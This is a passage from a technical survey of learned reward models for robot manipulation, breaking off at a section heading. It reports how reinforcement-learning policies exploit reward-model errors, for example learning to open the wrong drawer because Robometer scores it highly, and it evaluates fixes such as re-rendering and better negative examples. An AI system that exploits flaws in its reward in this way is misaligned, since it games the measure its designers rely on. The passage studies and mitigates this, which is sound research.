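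A common summary of such scores is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half:

A(S,F) = (1 / |S||F|) Σ_{s∈S} Σ_{f∈F} [ 1(r_s > r_f) + ½ · 1(r_s = r_f) ].

Here S is the set of successes, F is the set of failures, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An AUROC of 1 means every success outscores every failure. Random scores give about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means failures tend to outscore successes.

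Robometer's AUROC over all 512 attempts was 0.850, which looks respectable. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than chance.

The two figures are compatible because AUROC is an average over pairs. Each of the 88 successes forms a pair with each of the 424 failures. Only 72 of those failures involve the wrong drawer, so they account for a fraction

λ = 72 / (72 + 352) ≈ 0.17

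of the pairs. The average then splits exactly into two parts:

A(success, any failure) = λ A(success, wrong object) + (1 − λ) A(success, other failure)

0.850 ≈ 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914.

Most of the other failures made little progress, and Robometer ranks a success above one of them about 91% of the time. These easy comparisons largely determine the overall AUROC, which could range only from 0.76, if Robometer scored every wrong-object failure above every success, to 0.93, if it scored every one below. An engineer who sees only the overall 0.850 can't tell whether Robometer usually scores wrong-object failures above successes or below them.

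On a second drawer layout, Robometer was worse than chance at telling successes from wrong-object failures. Over 20,992 attempts by policies at various stages of training, its AUROC on that comparison was 0.372, although its overall AUROC was still 0.813. The initial policy for that layout had already been trained to some extent on Robometer's scores, which may have steered it towards failures that Robometer scores highly.

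To see what Robometer was responding to, the *CriticHack* researchers rescored 3,584 recorded attempts from the first layout and changed only the instruction.

| Instruction | Mean score when the robot opened the middle drawer | Mean score when it opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
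| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Asking for a cup brings every score close to zero, so the action in the instruction clearly matters, but which drawer it names hardly does. If anything, asking for the top drawer raises the score for opening the middle one. RoboReward-8B had the same problem. When the instruction named the top drawer, its average grade was 4.91 for opening the middle drawer and 4.83 for opening the top one.

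Subtracting each attempt's score under the upper-drawer instruction from its score under the middle-drawer instruction, to isolate the effect of the drawer's name, gives the higher result to attempts that opened the wrong drawer. From the table, the difference is 0.679 − 0.747 = −0.068 for attempts that opened the middle drawer and 0.619 − 0.602 = 0.017 for those that opened the upper one.

Robometer gives lower scores to attempts with the wrong object when that object looks different from the right one. In a stacking task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. When the decoy was nearly the same red, attempts that stacked it scored 0.52 or 0.67 on average, depending on where the decoy started. When the decoy was blue, they averaged 0.12 or 0.17. Each average covers just 15 to 26 attempts, but the gap between the colours is large.

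### Why false positives do more harm than false negatives

Training the drawer policy with Robometer as the reward raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training it on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-object failures roughly unchanged.

The *CriticHack* researchers explain this with a standard formula. Suppose that training maximises the average reward but also penalises the policy, with strength β, for straying from the initial policy π_0. The best policy then reweights each possible attempt τ according to its reward:

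π(τ) ∝ π_0(τ) e^{r(τ)/β}.

When β is large, so that the policy changes only a little, each outcome's share of attempts grows or shrinks in proportion to

(mean reward for that outcome) − (mean reward over all attempts).

On the first drawer layout, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Relative to the overall mean, these scores are 0.32 higher, 0.29 higher and 0.14 lower. Wrong-object failures should therefore become more common almost as fast as successes, while the other failures become less common. Scoring successes slightly higher does not prevent this, because a false positive only has to score above the average to become more common.

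A low reward for a successful attempt (a false negative) harms learning less than a high reward for a failed one (a false positive). *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) compared the two errors on a task in which an arm had to bring its hand close to a target point. The experiments corrupted the true reward either by giving each failure a fixed chance of earning the reward for success or by giving each success a fixed chance of losing it. The arm still learned when a very large share of successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as more failures earned rewards.

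They explain that a false positive draws the robot back to a situation where the task is not done. After a false negative, the robot can still learn from other successes that earn a reward, although it may learn more slowly and end up with a worse policy.

Part of the asymmetry arises because failures are much more common than successes, so equal error rates produce far more false rewards than missed ones. Suppose 10 steps in 1,000 reach the target. If half the successes lose their reward, the 5 remaining rewards are all correct. If half the failures gain one, there are 495 false rewards and only 10 true ones.

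Random errors are also less harmful than a learned reward's errors in one respect. They reward a given failure only some of the time, so reaching the target still earns the highest reward on average. A learned reward tends to make the same error whenever the robot repeats the failure, so the robot can learn to rely on that error.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar asymmetry in three game-like environments. Agents whose rewards came from VLMs that compared their behaviour with written instructions scored 41% to 49% below agents rewarded only for finding new situations. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the VLMs even rewarded agents for falling off cliffs.

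That comparison mixed both types of error, so they also built artificial rewards from the true subgoals. One version omitted some of the subgoal rewards. The other kept them all and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at various wrong locations. The false rewards lowered final scores more than the missing ones did.

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. If a reward never overstates how close an agent is to its goal, there is a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Missing rewards leave that limit in place, but false rewards can raise it, which makes a worse result possible, though not certain. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks, which were long and offered very few true rewards, may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

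False positives are also harder to notice. Schroeder and colleagues found that when training with general-purpose VLMs such as GPT-5 failed, the VLM still mostly scored the robot as successful, so an engineer who watched only the reward could easily miss the failure.

### Whether a stricter threshold is enough

If false positives are the main danger, an engineer might require a higher score before counting an attempt as a success. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with some success in *VLAW*. They used one model to generate videos of robots attempting tasks such as stacking blocks and drawing a circle, and a VLM to pick out the successful attempts for a policy to imitate. To check the VLM, they labelled 40 attempts by hand. When they asked it for a plain yes or no, it accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes.

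Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the VLM assigned a probability above 0.8 to the word "yes", which substantially reduced false positives. The stricter test may also have rejected more real successes, but this was tolerable because the system generated 500 imagined attempts per task and could discard many of them.

Whether the same remedy works elsewhere depends on how near-misses score relative to successes. Let n_S and n_W be the numbers of successes and wrong-object failures, and let a_S(c) and a_W(c) be the fractions of each that score above a threshold c. Among the accepted attempts, the number of wrong-object failures per success is

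(n_W / n_S) × (a_W(c) / a_S(c)).

Raising c improves this ratio only if it removes wrong-object failures faster than successes.

Robometer's published training recipe treats an attempt as successful if the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. *CriticHack* applied this test to 4,464 drawer-task attempts from policies in training against Robometer. The test accepted 73% of successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 2% of other failures. Wrong-object failures made up 25% of all the attempts and, by these rates, about 40% of those that passed. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, wrong-object failures still tended to earn more reward than successes under the recipe.

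On the second drawer layout, stricter selection by Robometer score raised the share of wrong-object failures. They made up 17% of all attempts, but 61% of the 256 highest-scoring attempts, 64% of the top 64 and 13 of the top 16. A filter that kept only the highest-scoring attempts would have given the robot mostly examples of the wrong drawer.

A false positive does more harm when passing the success test also ends the attempt. Robometer's recipe penalizes the robot for each step until it passes the test. In the drawer attempts, robots that pulled the wrong drawer passed at step 236 of 300 on average, while those that succeeded passed at step 295, perhaps because the upper drawer started partly open. Pulling the wrong drawer therefore led to about 59 fewer step penalties.

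Liang and colleagues saw a related problem on a real robot arm when they used RoboReward both to reward the robot and to decide when an attempt was over. RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Training with RoboReward raised success from 20% to 55%, while success reached 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, where a false success moved the robot to the second stage too soon, success stayed at 20% with RoboReward but reached 70% with Robometer. Robometer's good results on these tasks evidently did not extend to a choice between similar drawers.

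A high threshold can also leave too few rewards to learn from. Huang and colleagues tried giving a single reward only when the model's score passed a threshold set from known successes. With one of their two reward models, this raised the agent's score in a grid world from 12.4 to 31.2 but lowered it by 3.5% in Montezuma's Revenge, where true rewards were already scarce.

### Putting the other objects back

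When near-misses score as high as successes, the reward has to change. *CriticHack* does this by changing the images that Robometer scores, without retraining Robometer or labelling any attempts.

The method relies on a simulator that stores the position of everything at each step. After an attempt ends, the program goes back to the eight moments that Robometer will score. At each one, it moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were, and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the new images using the original instruction.

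If the instruction is to open the middle drawer, the upper and lower drawers go back to their starting positions. Attempts that opened the upper drawer now show an arm pulling back while the drawers stay still. Their average score falls from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes falls only from 0.64 to 0.61. By the growth formula, wrong-object failures should no longer increase.

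Training confirmed this. With the re-rendered reward, successes rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as when the researchers trained on true completion. The result was clearer in the stacking task. When the near-red decoy was in the position that Robometer favoured, ordinary training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training with re-rendered images eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

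The benefit also carried over from simulation to a real arm. In 120 drawer trials per reward, policies trained in simulation opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time if they had learned from re-rendered images and 24.2% of the time if they had learned from the original images. Their success rates were almost equal.

Rendering the images a second time without moving anything did not help, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. The researchers also tried a simpler rule that withheld all reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. This rule denied reward to every wrong-object failure, but also to 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, because the robot usually nudged another drawer on the way. Training under this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. A robot can tolerate many false negatives, as Lin and colleagues found, but some successes still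 have to receive a reward.

Re-rendering needs a simulator during training, and a simulator that tracks every object's position could often be used to check directly whether the task is done. With re-rendering, though, nobody has to write a separate success test for each task. The method cannot correct the scores of other near-misses, such as a missed drawer handle or a toy held above a towel, because in those attempts the instruction names the object that is in the wrong state.

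## Choosing the training target

Putting the objects back corrects a reward model's scores after training. A builder can also change what the model learns to predict. Most video-trained reward models learn to predict elapsed time or something close to it, which they can often do from the hand's path alone.

### A toy case with two cues

In this invented case, true progress p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model sees two cues. The hand cue h is p plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The object cue o is p plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, because the object is small and partly hidden. All the training clips are steady successes, so the time label t/T equals p. The linear formula with the smallest squared error is

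score = 0.05 + 0.81h + 0.09o.

The hand is weighted nine times as heavily as the object because the hand's noise has a ninth of the variance. More video of successes would give more precise estimates of the same weights.

When the hand finishes its path but the object doesn't move, h = 1 and o = 0. This near-miss scores 0.86, while a success scores 0.95. A more flexible model would not help, because even the best possible predictor trained on these successes would give the near-miss about 0.87. In the training data, a finished hand path always meant a nearly finished task, so the predictor would treat the unusual object reading as noise.

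Now let half the data be failures in which the hand completes its path and the object doesn't move, and label all their frames 0. The best linear fit becomes

score = 0.01 + 0.23h + 0.49o,

which gives the near-miss 0.24 and the success 0.73. The success loses some of its score because a linear formula cannot express "both cues must be present". The best predictor of any form would give about 0.01 and 0.92.

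The label matters as much as the footage. If the same failures are labeled t/T, as they would be by an automatic pipeline, the fitted reward becomes 0.05 + 0.88h + 0.03o. The near-miss then scores 0.93 and the success 0.96, so the extra failures make the reward worse. A real network also has to learn its own features, so these figures show the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size.

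### Which cues satisfy VIP and HOLD

VIP's training objective looks quite different from a regression on time. It takes a stretch of a clip with first frame o_0 and last frame g, and two neighbouring frames o and o′ from in between. Writing d(o) for the embedding distance ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, the loss is

L = (1 − γ) · mean d(o_0) + log mean exp( k(o) + γ d(o′) − d(o) ),

where k(o) is 0 if o is the goal frame and 1 otherwise. (The final formula that Ma and colleagues print has the opposite signs on the last two distances, but their derivation leads to these.)

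The first term pulls the opening frame towards the goal frame. A network could minimize this term alone by encoding only what stays the same throughout the clip, such as the kitchen, or by giving every image the same embedding. The second term rules this out. It is small when d(o) exceeds γd(o′) by 1 or more, so the distance has to drop at every step. If d(o) exceeds γd(o′) by exactly 1 each time, d(o) is the discounted number of steps left, which is how Ma and colleagues interpret it.

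To keep the second term small, a cue has to move towards its final value between every pair of neighbouring frames. A hand that travels throughout the clip does this, and so does a head that turns gradually. A microwave door stays still while the hand reaches for it, so an embedding of the door alone would have d(o) = d(o′) for all those frames. Its loss would usually be higher than that of an embedding that can also use the hand, and never lower. The exponential strengthens this effect because the worst steps dominate the average.

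Ma and colleagues value this steady decline because it gives the robot something to follow, and their comparisons support this view. They also trained a network that kept a squared version of the step-by-step requirement and dropped the first term. In the simulated kitchen, this network beat all the earlier networks on the easier tasks but was far less effective than VIP on the harder ones.

HOLD's regression predicts the number of frames between two images. It is less demanding because it can use any cue that reveals where both images fall in the clip, whether or not the cue moves towards anything. It also has an advantage over VIP, whose distance is the same in both directions. HOLD's prediction depends on the order of the two images, so it can learn that a cup takes longer to pick up than to drop.

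However, both images come from the same clip, so HOLD only trains on goals the person went on to reach. Tian and colleagues warn that a distance trained this way will underestimate how far away other goals are. They got poor results when they tried it, so they added pairs with similar arm poses. For a given frame, they searched all their recordings for frames with nearly the same joint angles and treated those as goals the robot had not reached. The angles come from sensors in the robot's joints, and a video of a person doesn't include them.

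Alakuijala and colleagues also built a second version of HOLD with a time-contrastive loss. For each frame s, it takes one frame s_p within 0.2 seconds and another, s_n, more than 0.4 seconds away, and trains an embedding f until

‖f(s) − f(s_p)‖² + m < ‖f(s) − f(s_n)‖²,

with a margin m of 0.2. Any cue that visibly changes within about half a second will do. An object at rest cannot satisfy the inequality at all. If a cup stands still for two seconds, frames from the beginning and end of that time must still lie apart, so f has to encode something other than the cup. During a reach, that is most likely the hand or the camera.

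Even so, robots trained with the contrastive version did better than those trained with the regression on the pushing task, and on the drawer task when they also got a success signal. A reward can evidently work better even if its training target permits bad cues. The regression may have done worse because exact times are hard to predict. On held-out human clips averaging 45 frames, it was off by 17 or 18 frames.

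Fitting the training target more closely would not necessarily have helped. Alakuijala and colleagues tried different network designs for both versions of HOLD. For each version, the design that trained robots better was less accurate at ordering the frames of human clips than the other design. They conclude that scores on human video did not predict results on the robot.

A model trained to predict t/T can rely on any cue that rises steadily from the start of a clip to the end. If it sees a sequence of frames, it can also use the number of frames. Predicting t/T also requires knowing the clip's full length, but at frame 40 the model cannot know whether the clip will last 60 frames or 100 unless the images show how much work is left.

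### When counting frames does as well as looking

How much a progress predictor uses its images is a question that de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023), in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, tested directly. They took three published progress predictors and two standard networks, trained them on t/T, and compared them with a rule that never looks at an image:

prediction at frame i = average of i/T over all training videos with at least i frames.

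One experiment replaced every frame with random noise, so a network with memory could only count frames. On UCF101-24, which contains clips of sports and everyday activities, four of the five networks did at least as well with noise as with the real video. The results were similar on Breakfast, which shows people cooking. None of the networks beat frame counting on either dataset. On Cholec80, which contains 80 recordings of gallbladder surgery, the real images helped, and two networks did slightly better than frame counting.

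De Boer and colleagues then trained on random excerpts played at random speeds, so that counting would no longer work. On UCF101-24, all five networks did about as well as a rule that always answers 50%.

A control dataset contained 1,000 tiny videos of a progress bar that fills at an uneven rate, each between 19 and 145 frames long. Estimating progress by counting frames was off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and every network did better. The networks could therefore use images when the images plainly showed progress. Predictions on the surgery videos also responded to the images, shifting when the first instrument appeared and again when the collection bag came out near the end.

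de Boer and colleagues mainly blame the datasets. Some activities in UCF101-24, such as walking a dog, have no clear end, and the networks overfitted. The networks are also older and smaller than the VLMs in current reward models. Nor is this quite the hand shortcut, since on two datasets the networks learned hardly any useful visual cue, right or wrong. But the study shows that a low error on t/T can come from the clock alone, and anyone training on it can compute the frame-counting baseline in a few lines of code.

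### Pauses, slips and second attempts

People in real recordings don't work at a steady pace. Suppose that opening a microwave takes 80 frames of work and that the door is half open after 40 of them. Without a pause, the half-open door gets the label 40/80 = 0.5. A 20-frame pause lengthens the clip to 100 frames, so the half-open door gets 60/100 = 0.6 if the pause comes before that point and 40/100 = 0.4 if it comes after.

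The labels during the pause cause a different problem, because they rise by 0.2 while neither the hand nor the door moves. A network can fit that rise only by using an irrelevant cue, such as a drifting camera, changing light or the frame count. If it finds one, it learns to predict progress when nothing is happening; otherwise it will predict an average label for those frames, which makes the scale less precise but is fairly harmless.

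Slips are worse because the label rises while the task goes backwards. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, give the example of a cup that falls out of the gripper on its way to a shelf. They pay the robot for changes in predicted progress p, on top of the environment's own reward:

r_t = r_env + β(γp_{t+1} − p_t).

If the prediction rises from 0.60 to 0.65 as the cup falls, then with β = 1 and γ close to 1, the robot receives a reward of about 0.05 for dropping it.

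In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how reward models handle such moments. They recorded a real robot arm picking up a spoon, stacking blocks, folding a towel and opening a drawer, and marked each point where the operator began to correct a mistake. A good model should give that point a lower value than the moments before the mistake and after the recovery. The table also gives each model's value-order correlation (VOC), which is 1 when predicted progress exactly follows the order of frames in a clean success.

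| Model | VOC on clean successes | How often the value was higher before the mistake | How often the value was higher after the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL (their own) | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

A clock would score 1, 0 and 1. Robometer comes closest to this pattern, but it did react to the dropped marker, and Liang and colleagues show other examples in which its predicted progress levels off when the robot stalls. Its weakness may be in detecting smaller errors, such as a poor grasp or a misaligned block.

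Robometer and TOPReward were not trained on these four tasks, so the fairest comparison is between ReTVL and RECAP-Value. Both started from Robometer's network and were trained on the same 30 recordings per task, but RECAP-Value's target was the number of steps left before success.

Qin and colleagues then used each of these two models to decide how strongly a robot should imitate each part of a larger set of flawed recordings. Average success over the four tasks was 41% when the robot copied everything equally, 63% with RECAP-Value's weights and 80% with ReTVL's. Much of the difference comes from how the two models weighted bad actions. In a separate test set, actions that people had marked as bad got an average weight of 0.54 from RECAP-Value and 0.11 from ReTVL.

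### Targets that can stand still or fall

**Shuffled frames.** GVL shuffles the frames so that the VLM can't use the frame count as a cue, but the VLM can still sort them by the position of the hand. The method also needs a capable model. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tested GVL on 33 sets of successful robot recordings and got an average VOC of 0.57 with Gemini-2.5-Pro, 0.22 with Qwen3-VL-8B and about zero with Molmo2-8B.

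TOPReward, the method Chen and colleagues propose, uses the probability of the answer "true". With Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised VOC to 0.87. They suspect that smaller models follow video reasonably well but are bad at writing out numbers. However, TOPReward scores longer and longer openings of the clip with the frames in order, which brings back the cue that shuffling removed. Chen and colleagues report that time alone does not explain its scores.

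**Reversed and repeated frames.** *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on a network that models how video unfolds. According to Nie and colleagues, the network is trained on sequences that play forwards, repeat frames or play backwards, with labels that rise, stay level or fall to match. This takes almost no extra work and means that later frames no longer always show more progress. Wang and colleagues report leading results on both expert recordings and 800 flawed attempts with human-labelled frames.

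But reversal does not remove the hand shortcut, because the hand and the object retrace their paths together. In the toy case, h and o would still be p plus the same noise, and the best fit would still be 0.05 + 0.81h + 0.09o. Nie and colleagues raise the related objection that editing a successful clip cannot produce a failure state that the clip never contained.

**Retry labels.** For ReTVL, someone marks the single moment when a correction begins. Training then compares pairs of moments near the mark. The one that should have the higher value, h⁺, may come from before the mistake or after the recovery, and the one that should have the lower value, h⁻, lies closer to the mark. The loss for each pair is

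−w · log σ( (V(h⁺) − V(h⁻)) / τ ),

where V is the predicted value, σ is the logistic function, τ sets how sharp the comparison is, and the weight w shrinks as h⁺ gets further from the mark. Frames outside these neighbourhoods keep their time labels.

Qin and colleagues also tried drawing a dip into the t/T curve around each retry and training on the modified curve. The resulting model gave a higher value to the moments before the mistake only 49% of the time, compared with 74% for pairwise training. Annotators can tell that one moment is worse than another more easily than they can tell how much worse it is, and drawing a dip requires specifying the amount.

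The method assumes that the correction works, which is not true of every retry. The arm usually backs away before trying again, so a model could also learn to treat the retreat as a cue to lower the value. That cue would not help when a robot misses the microwave handle and carries on.

**Progress relations.** Nie and colleagues extend the idea to stalls and to losses that the robot never recovers from. After a drop, for example, the predicted progress p_t should be below the predictions for the reference moment before the drop, p_a, and for the recovery, p_r. The loss is

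max(0, p_t − min(p_a, p_r) + margin)².

This says which way progress went, so nobody has to decide how much a dropped cup is worth.

On four simulated tasks, a robot trained with a reward model that learned from time labels alone had an average success rate of 19.6% over the whole of training. Adding progress relations to the reward model's training target raised this to 36.7%. With the extra recordings kept but the relation loss switched off, the rate was 19.1%, so the improvement came from the relations rather than the extra recordings.

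**Preferences between attempts.** A person or a VLM can also judge which of two attempts was better, as in Robometer's training. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that such judgements are usually easier to collect than accurate progress scores, though a builder still has to turn them into a reward. They remove the hand shortcut only when the hand's movement doesn't reveal which attempt was better, as when a success and a near-miss have the same hand path and differ only in what happens to the object. If the arm never moved in the failed attempt, the model can still use the hand to predict the preference.

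In Nie and colleagues' experiment, adding preferences to time labels gave 19.4%, no better than time labels alone. They argue that judging a whole attempt doesn't show when things went wrong. Both failed and successful attempts can mix real progress with mistakes. The evidence is one comparison on four tasks, run by researchers proposing the rival method, but their argument is sound for a reward that has to guide each step.

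**Stage labels.** An annotator can divide a task into stages, such as reaching the handle, gripping it and opening the door, and give each a fixed range of progress. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for these models, lists several that use such labels. Because the ranges are fixed, a pause during the reach no longer changes the label of a half-open door. Stage boundaries are also visible landmarks like those that helped in the surgery videos. But if labels within a stage still depend on elapsed time, the model can learn to judge progress in that stage from the hand instead of the object.

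*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) adds frame-by-frame error labels to stage labels, so the target can fall as well as rise. Its dataset contains 3,156 robot recordings of parcel handling and medicine-bottle storage, totalling a little over 15 hours. These detailed labels give a model the most direct information about the task state, but someone has to define the stages again for each new task.

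| Target or method | Cues it can leave in | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Anything that changes steadily, including the frame count | Successful clips only |
| Shuffled frames | Positions of the hand and camera | A strong VLM, and the frames have to be available together |
| Reversed and repeated frames | Positions of the hand and camera | Some extra processing |
| Retry labels | The arm's retreat before a new attempt | One mark per retry |
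| Progress relations | Anything else that changes when progress is lost | A reference moment and an interval for each event |
| Preferences | Any other difference between the two attempts | One judgement per pair |
| Stage labels | Steady changes within a stage | Stage definitions for each task and boundaries in each clip |

### Why builders keep time labels

The more informative targets all need labels that not every video comes with. Nie and colleagues trained their model with time labels on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human video before adding any progress relations. Labelling events in that much video would be a very large project.

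The amount of training data matters even when the training target stays the same. Ma and colleagues trained one copy of VIP on Ego4D and others on the 20 or 30 recordings available for each of four real tasks. With the Ego4D version, the robot succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials, depending on the task. With the versions trained on the task recordings, it never succeeded, and a safety check usually had to stop the arm. Both the reward and the robot's view of the scene depended on VIP, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

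On clean successes, time labels are also roughly right. Alakuijala and colleagues point out that a hand must approach an object from the left before it can push it to the right. The reach is real progress, and a reward that ignored it would give an untrained policy nothing to learn from. They also argue that the labels only need to rank situations in the right order, so a robot that works at half a person's speed can still use them.

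Time labels also set the scale of the model's predictions. When Nie and colleagues continued training with progress relations alone, the model satisfied 59% of the relations in a test set, more than with time labels alone (42%) or with both (54%). But its predictions within an attempt varied by only 0.002 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting reward was almost flat, and robots trained on it did worse than those trained with both kinds of label. Qin and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they removed the time and outcome labels. Their model became slightly better at spotting mistakes but worse at ordering clean successes.

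Both groups therefore use time labels where the recording went smoothly and comparisons where it did not. Nie and colleagues adapted their model to a new task with five successful and five flawed attempts, and marking the events in the flawed ones took only about a minute. After 30 minutes of training on real insertion tasks such as plugging in a cable, robots succeeded 60% of the time with this reward and 38% with Robometer adapted on the same ten attempts. The two models also differ in their underlying network and earlier training, so the choice of target probably accounts for only part of the difference.

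## Choosing the failed attempts to train on

Marking where an attempt went wrong helps only if the recordings contain the right mistakes. In the toy case with two cues, training on failures shifted the learned reward's weight to the object only because the hand finished its path in every failed attempt.

A negative example is a training example of a failed, incomplete or mismatched attempt. It discourages the reward model from using a visual cue as a shortcut only if that cue looks the same in the negative example as in a successful attempt.

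More successful attempts cannot replace failed ones in the training data. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) consider the proposal that a reward model could instead estimate its own uncertainty. They reply that a false positive rate depends on failures, so a builder who has only successes has almost nothing to calibrate it against.

### Failures made from successful videos

The easiest way to make a negative example is to play a successful video forward and then partly backward. ReWiND made this technique known, and Liang and colleagues use it in Robometer. They pick three frames of a recording, play it forward from the first to the third, then backward to the second. In a 100-frame recording of a robot lifting a cup, a clip might run from frame 20 to frame 80 and back to frame 50, so its labels rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and then fall to 0.5. Sometimes they reverse the whole stretch.

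Reversed clips cover failures in which the robot carries an object back or pushes a drawer shut again, but they don't show what a drop looks like. In a reversed grasp, the gripper lowers the cup to where it first stood, opens and draws back. In a real drop, the cup falls within a few frames, while the gripper may keep moving towards the shelf. If it does, a model that has learned to lower its score when the arm retreats would keep raising the score after the cup has fallen.

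RoboReward also makes negatives by cutting successful videos short at preset early, middle and late points while keeping the instruction. A VLM then checks that each clip deserves its grade on a scale of 1 to 5. These clips train the model not to give unfinished tasks the top grade. But the arm also stops early in them, so the model may be able to grade them from the arm's position alone.

The other way is to keep the video and change the instruction. A VLM describes a successful video in detail, a language model proposes instructions that the video would satisfy partly or not at all, and a final check discards the poor ones. Lee and colleagues give the example of a video in which a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The instruction "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit, and "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. Because the same video appears with both high and low grades,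 the model can't predict all the grades correctly from the images alone.

It matters how close the new instruction is to what the robot did, because a model can reject "clean the pot" without working out which vegetable the robot moved. To learn to recognise the wrong drawer, it needs instructions that name the drawer next to the one the robot used. Robometer also trains on mismatched instructions, yet it barely distinguished the named drawer from the one beside it, perhaps because few of its mismatches were that close. The robot does something competently in all these videos, so none of them shows a missed grasp.

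Lee and colleagues measured what the added negatives contribute by training their 4-billion-parameter model on three mixtures. They report the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the predicted grade and the true one:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted grade − true grade|.

| Training data | MAE on the whole benchmark | MAE on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
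| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Adding made-up negatives appears to help a lot in the first column, but it made practically no difference in the second, which covers RoboArena. RoboArena is a collection of policy trials scored by people, and it is the only part of this benchmark with naturally occurring failures. The original recordings in the rest of the benchmark are all successful demonstrations, so the low-graded examples there come from the same cutting and relabelling as the training data. The experiment therefore shows that this training carries over to new tasks, but it gives much less evidence about whether a model trained on made-up negatives recognises real failures.

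The 1.450 probably also has another cause. In that mixture, every video from Open X-Embodiment had the top grade and all the failures came from RoboArena's single type of robot, so the look of the laboratory predicted the grade. Collecting failures in one place and successes in another creates the same shortcut. Liang and colleagues guard against it by drawing half of their mismatched pairs from within a single dataset.

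### Simulated and real failures

A simulator can produce many failures and record the outcome of each. For LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, Liang and colleagues replayed successful demonstrations with random noise added to every action and kept the attempts that failed. In these attempts, the arm can follow roughly the right path without moving the object, which is the kind of training example needed for the missed handle.

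The noise may have visible side effects, though, such as a shakier arm. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) warns that a model can do well on constructed failures by recognising traces of how they were made. Noise is also unlikely to make a robot confidently choose the wrong object, a mistake that trained policies readily make.

Real failed attempts don't have these traces, but they are scarce and hard to label. Robometer's training set, RBM-1M, has about 1.06 million recordings. About 140,000 come from collections that deliberately mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. One of the real collections, SOAR, comes from robots that practised on their own while a VLM labelled the results. Its labels were so unreliable that Liang and colleagues filtered out 45% of its recordings.

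Liang and colleagues pair a failed attempt with a successful one at the same instruction and train Robometer to prefer the success. Both clips have eight frames, so Robometer can't use length to pick the better one.

To find out what this adds, they compared the order of the model's final rewards with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Their measure is Kendall's τ:

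τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. The table also gives the average final reward for successes minus the average for failures.

| Training | τ, simulated test | Reward gap, simulated test | τ, real test | Reward gap, real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
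| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

For the simulated test, the model trained on 1,709 successful LIBERO demonstrations, and for the last row, it also trained on 1,929 failures. For the real test, it trained on RBM-1M and scored recordings from three institutions not in the training data.

If there were no ties, the three values of τ on the real test would mean the model ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. Most of that improvement came from comparisons with rewound videos and with videos of other tasks, before the model saw any failed attempts. Adding failed attempts then gave a smaller but useful improvement. Failed attempts helped more on the simulated test, but the same noise procedure produced both its test failures and the training failures.

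Liang and colleagues also removed one source of comparisons at a time. On the real test, τ fell from 0.643 to 0.585 without pairs of better and worse attempts, to 0.560 without mismatched tasks, and to 0.480 without rewound videos. Rewinding mattered most, which is surprising because a rewound video looks so little like most failures. This may be because every recording can be rewound, while failed attempts exist for only some tasks and robots.

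These gains also extended to robot training. On two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies learned fastest when the reward model had trained on failed attempts as well as comparisons.

However, the network must be able to learn from the failures. Liang and colleagues trained an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, which did not start from a pretrained VLM, on the same LIBERO data and training targets, and its τ was −0.14.

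### What human evaluators object to

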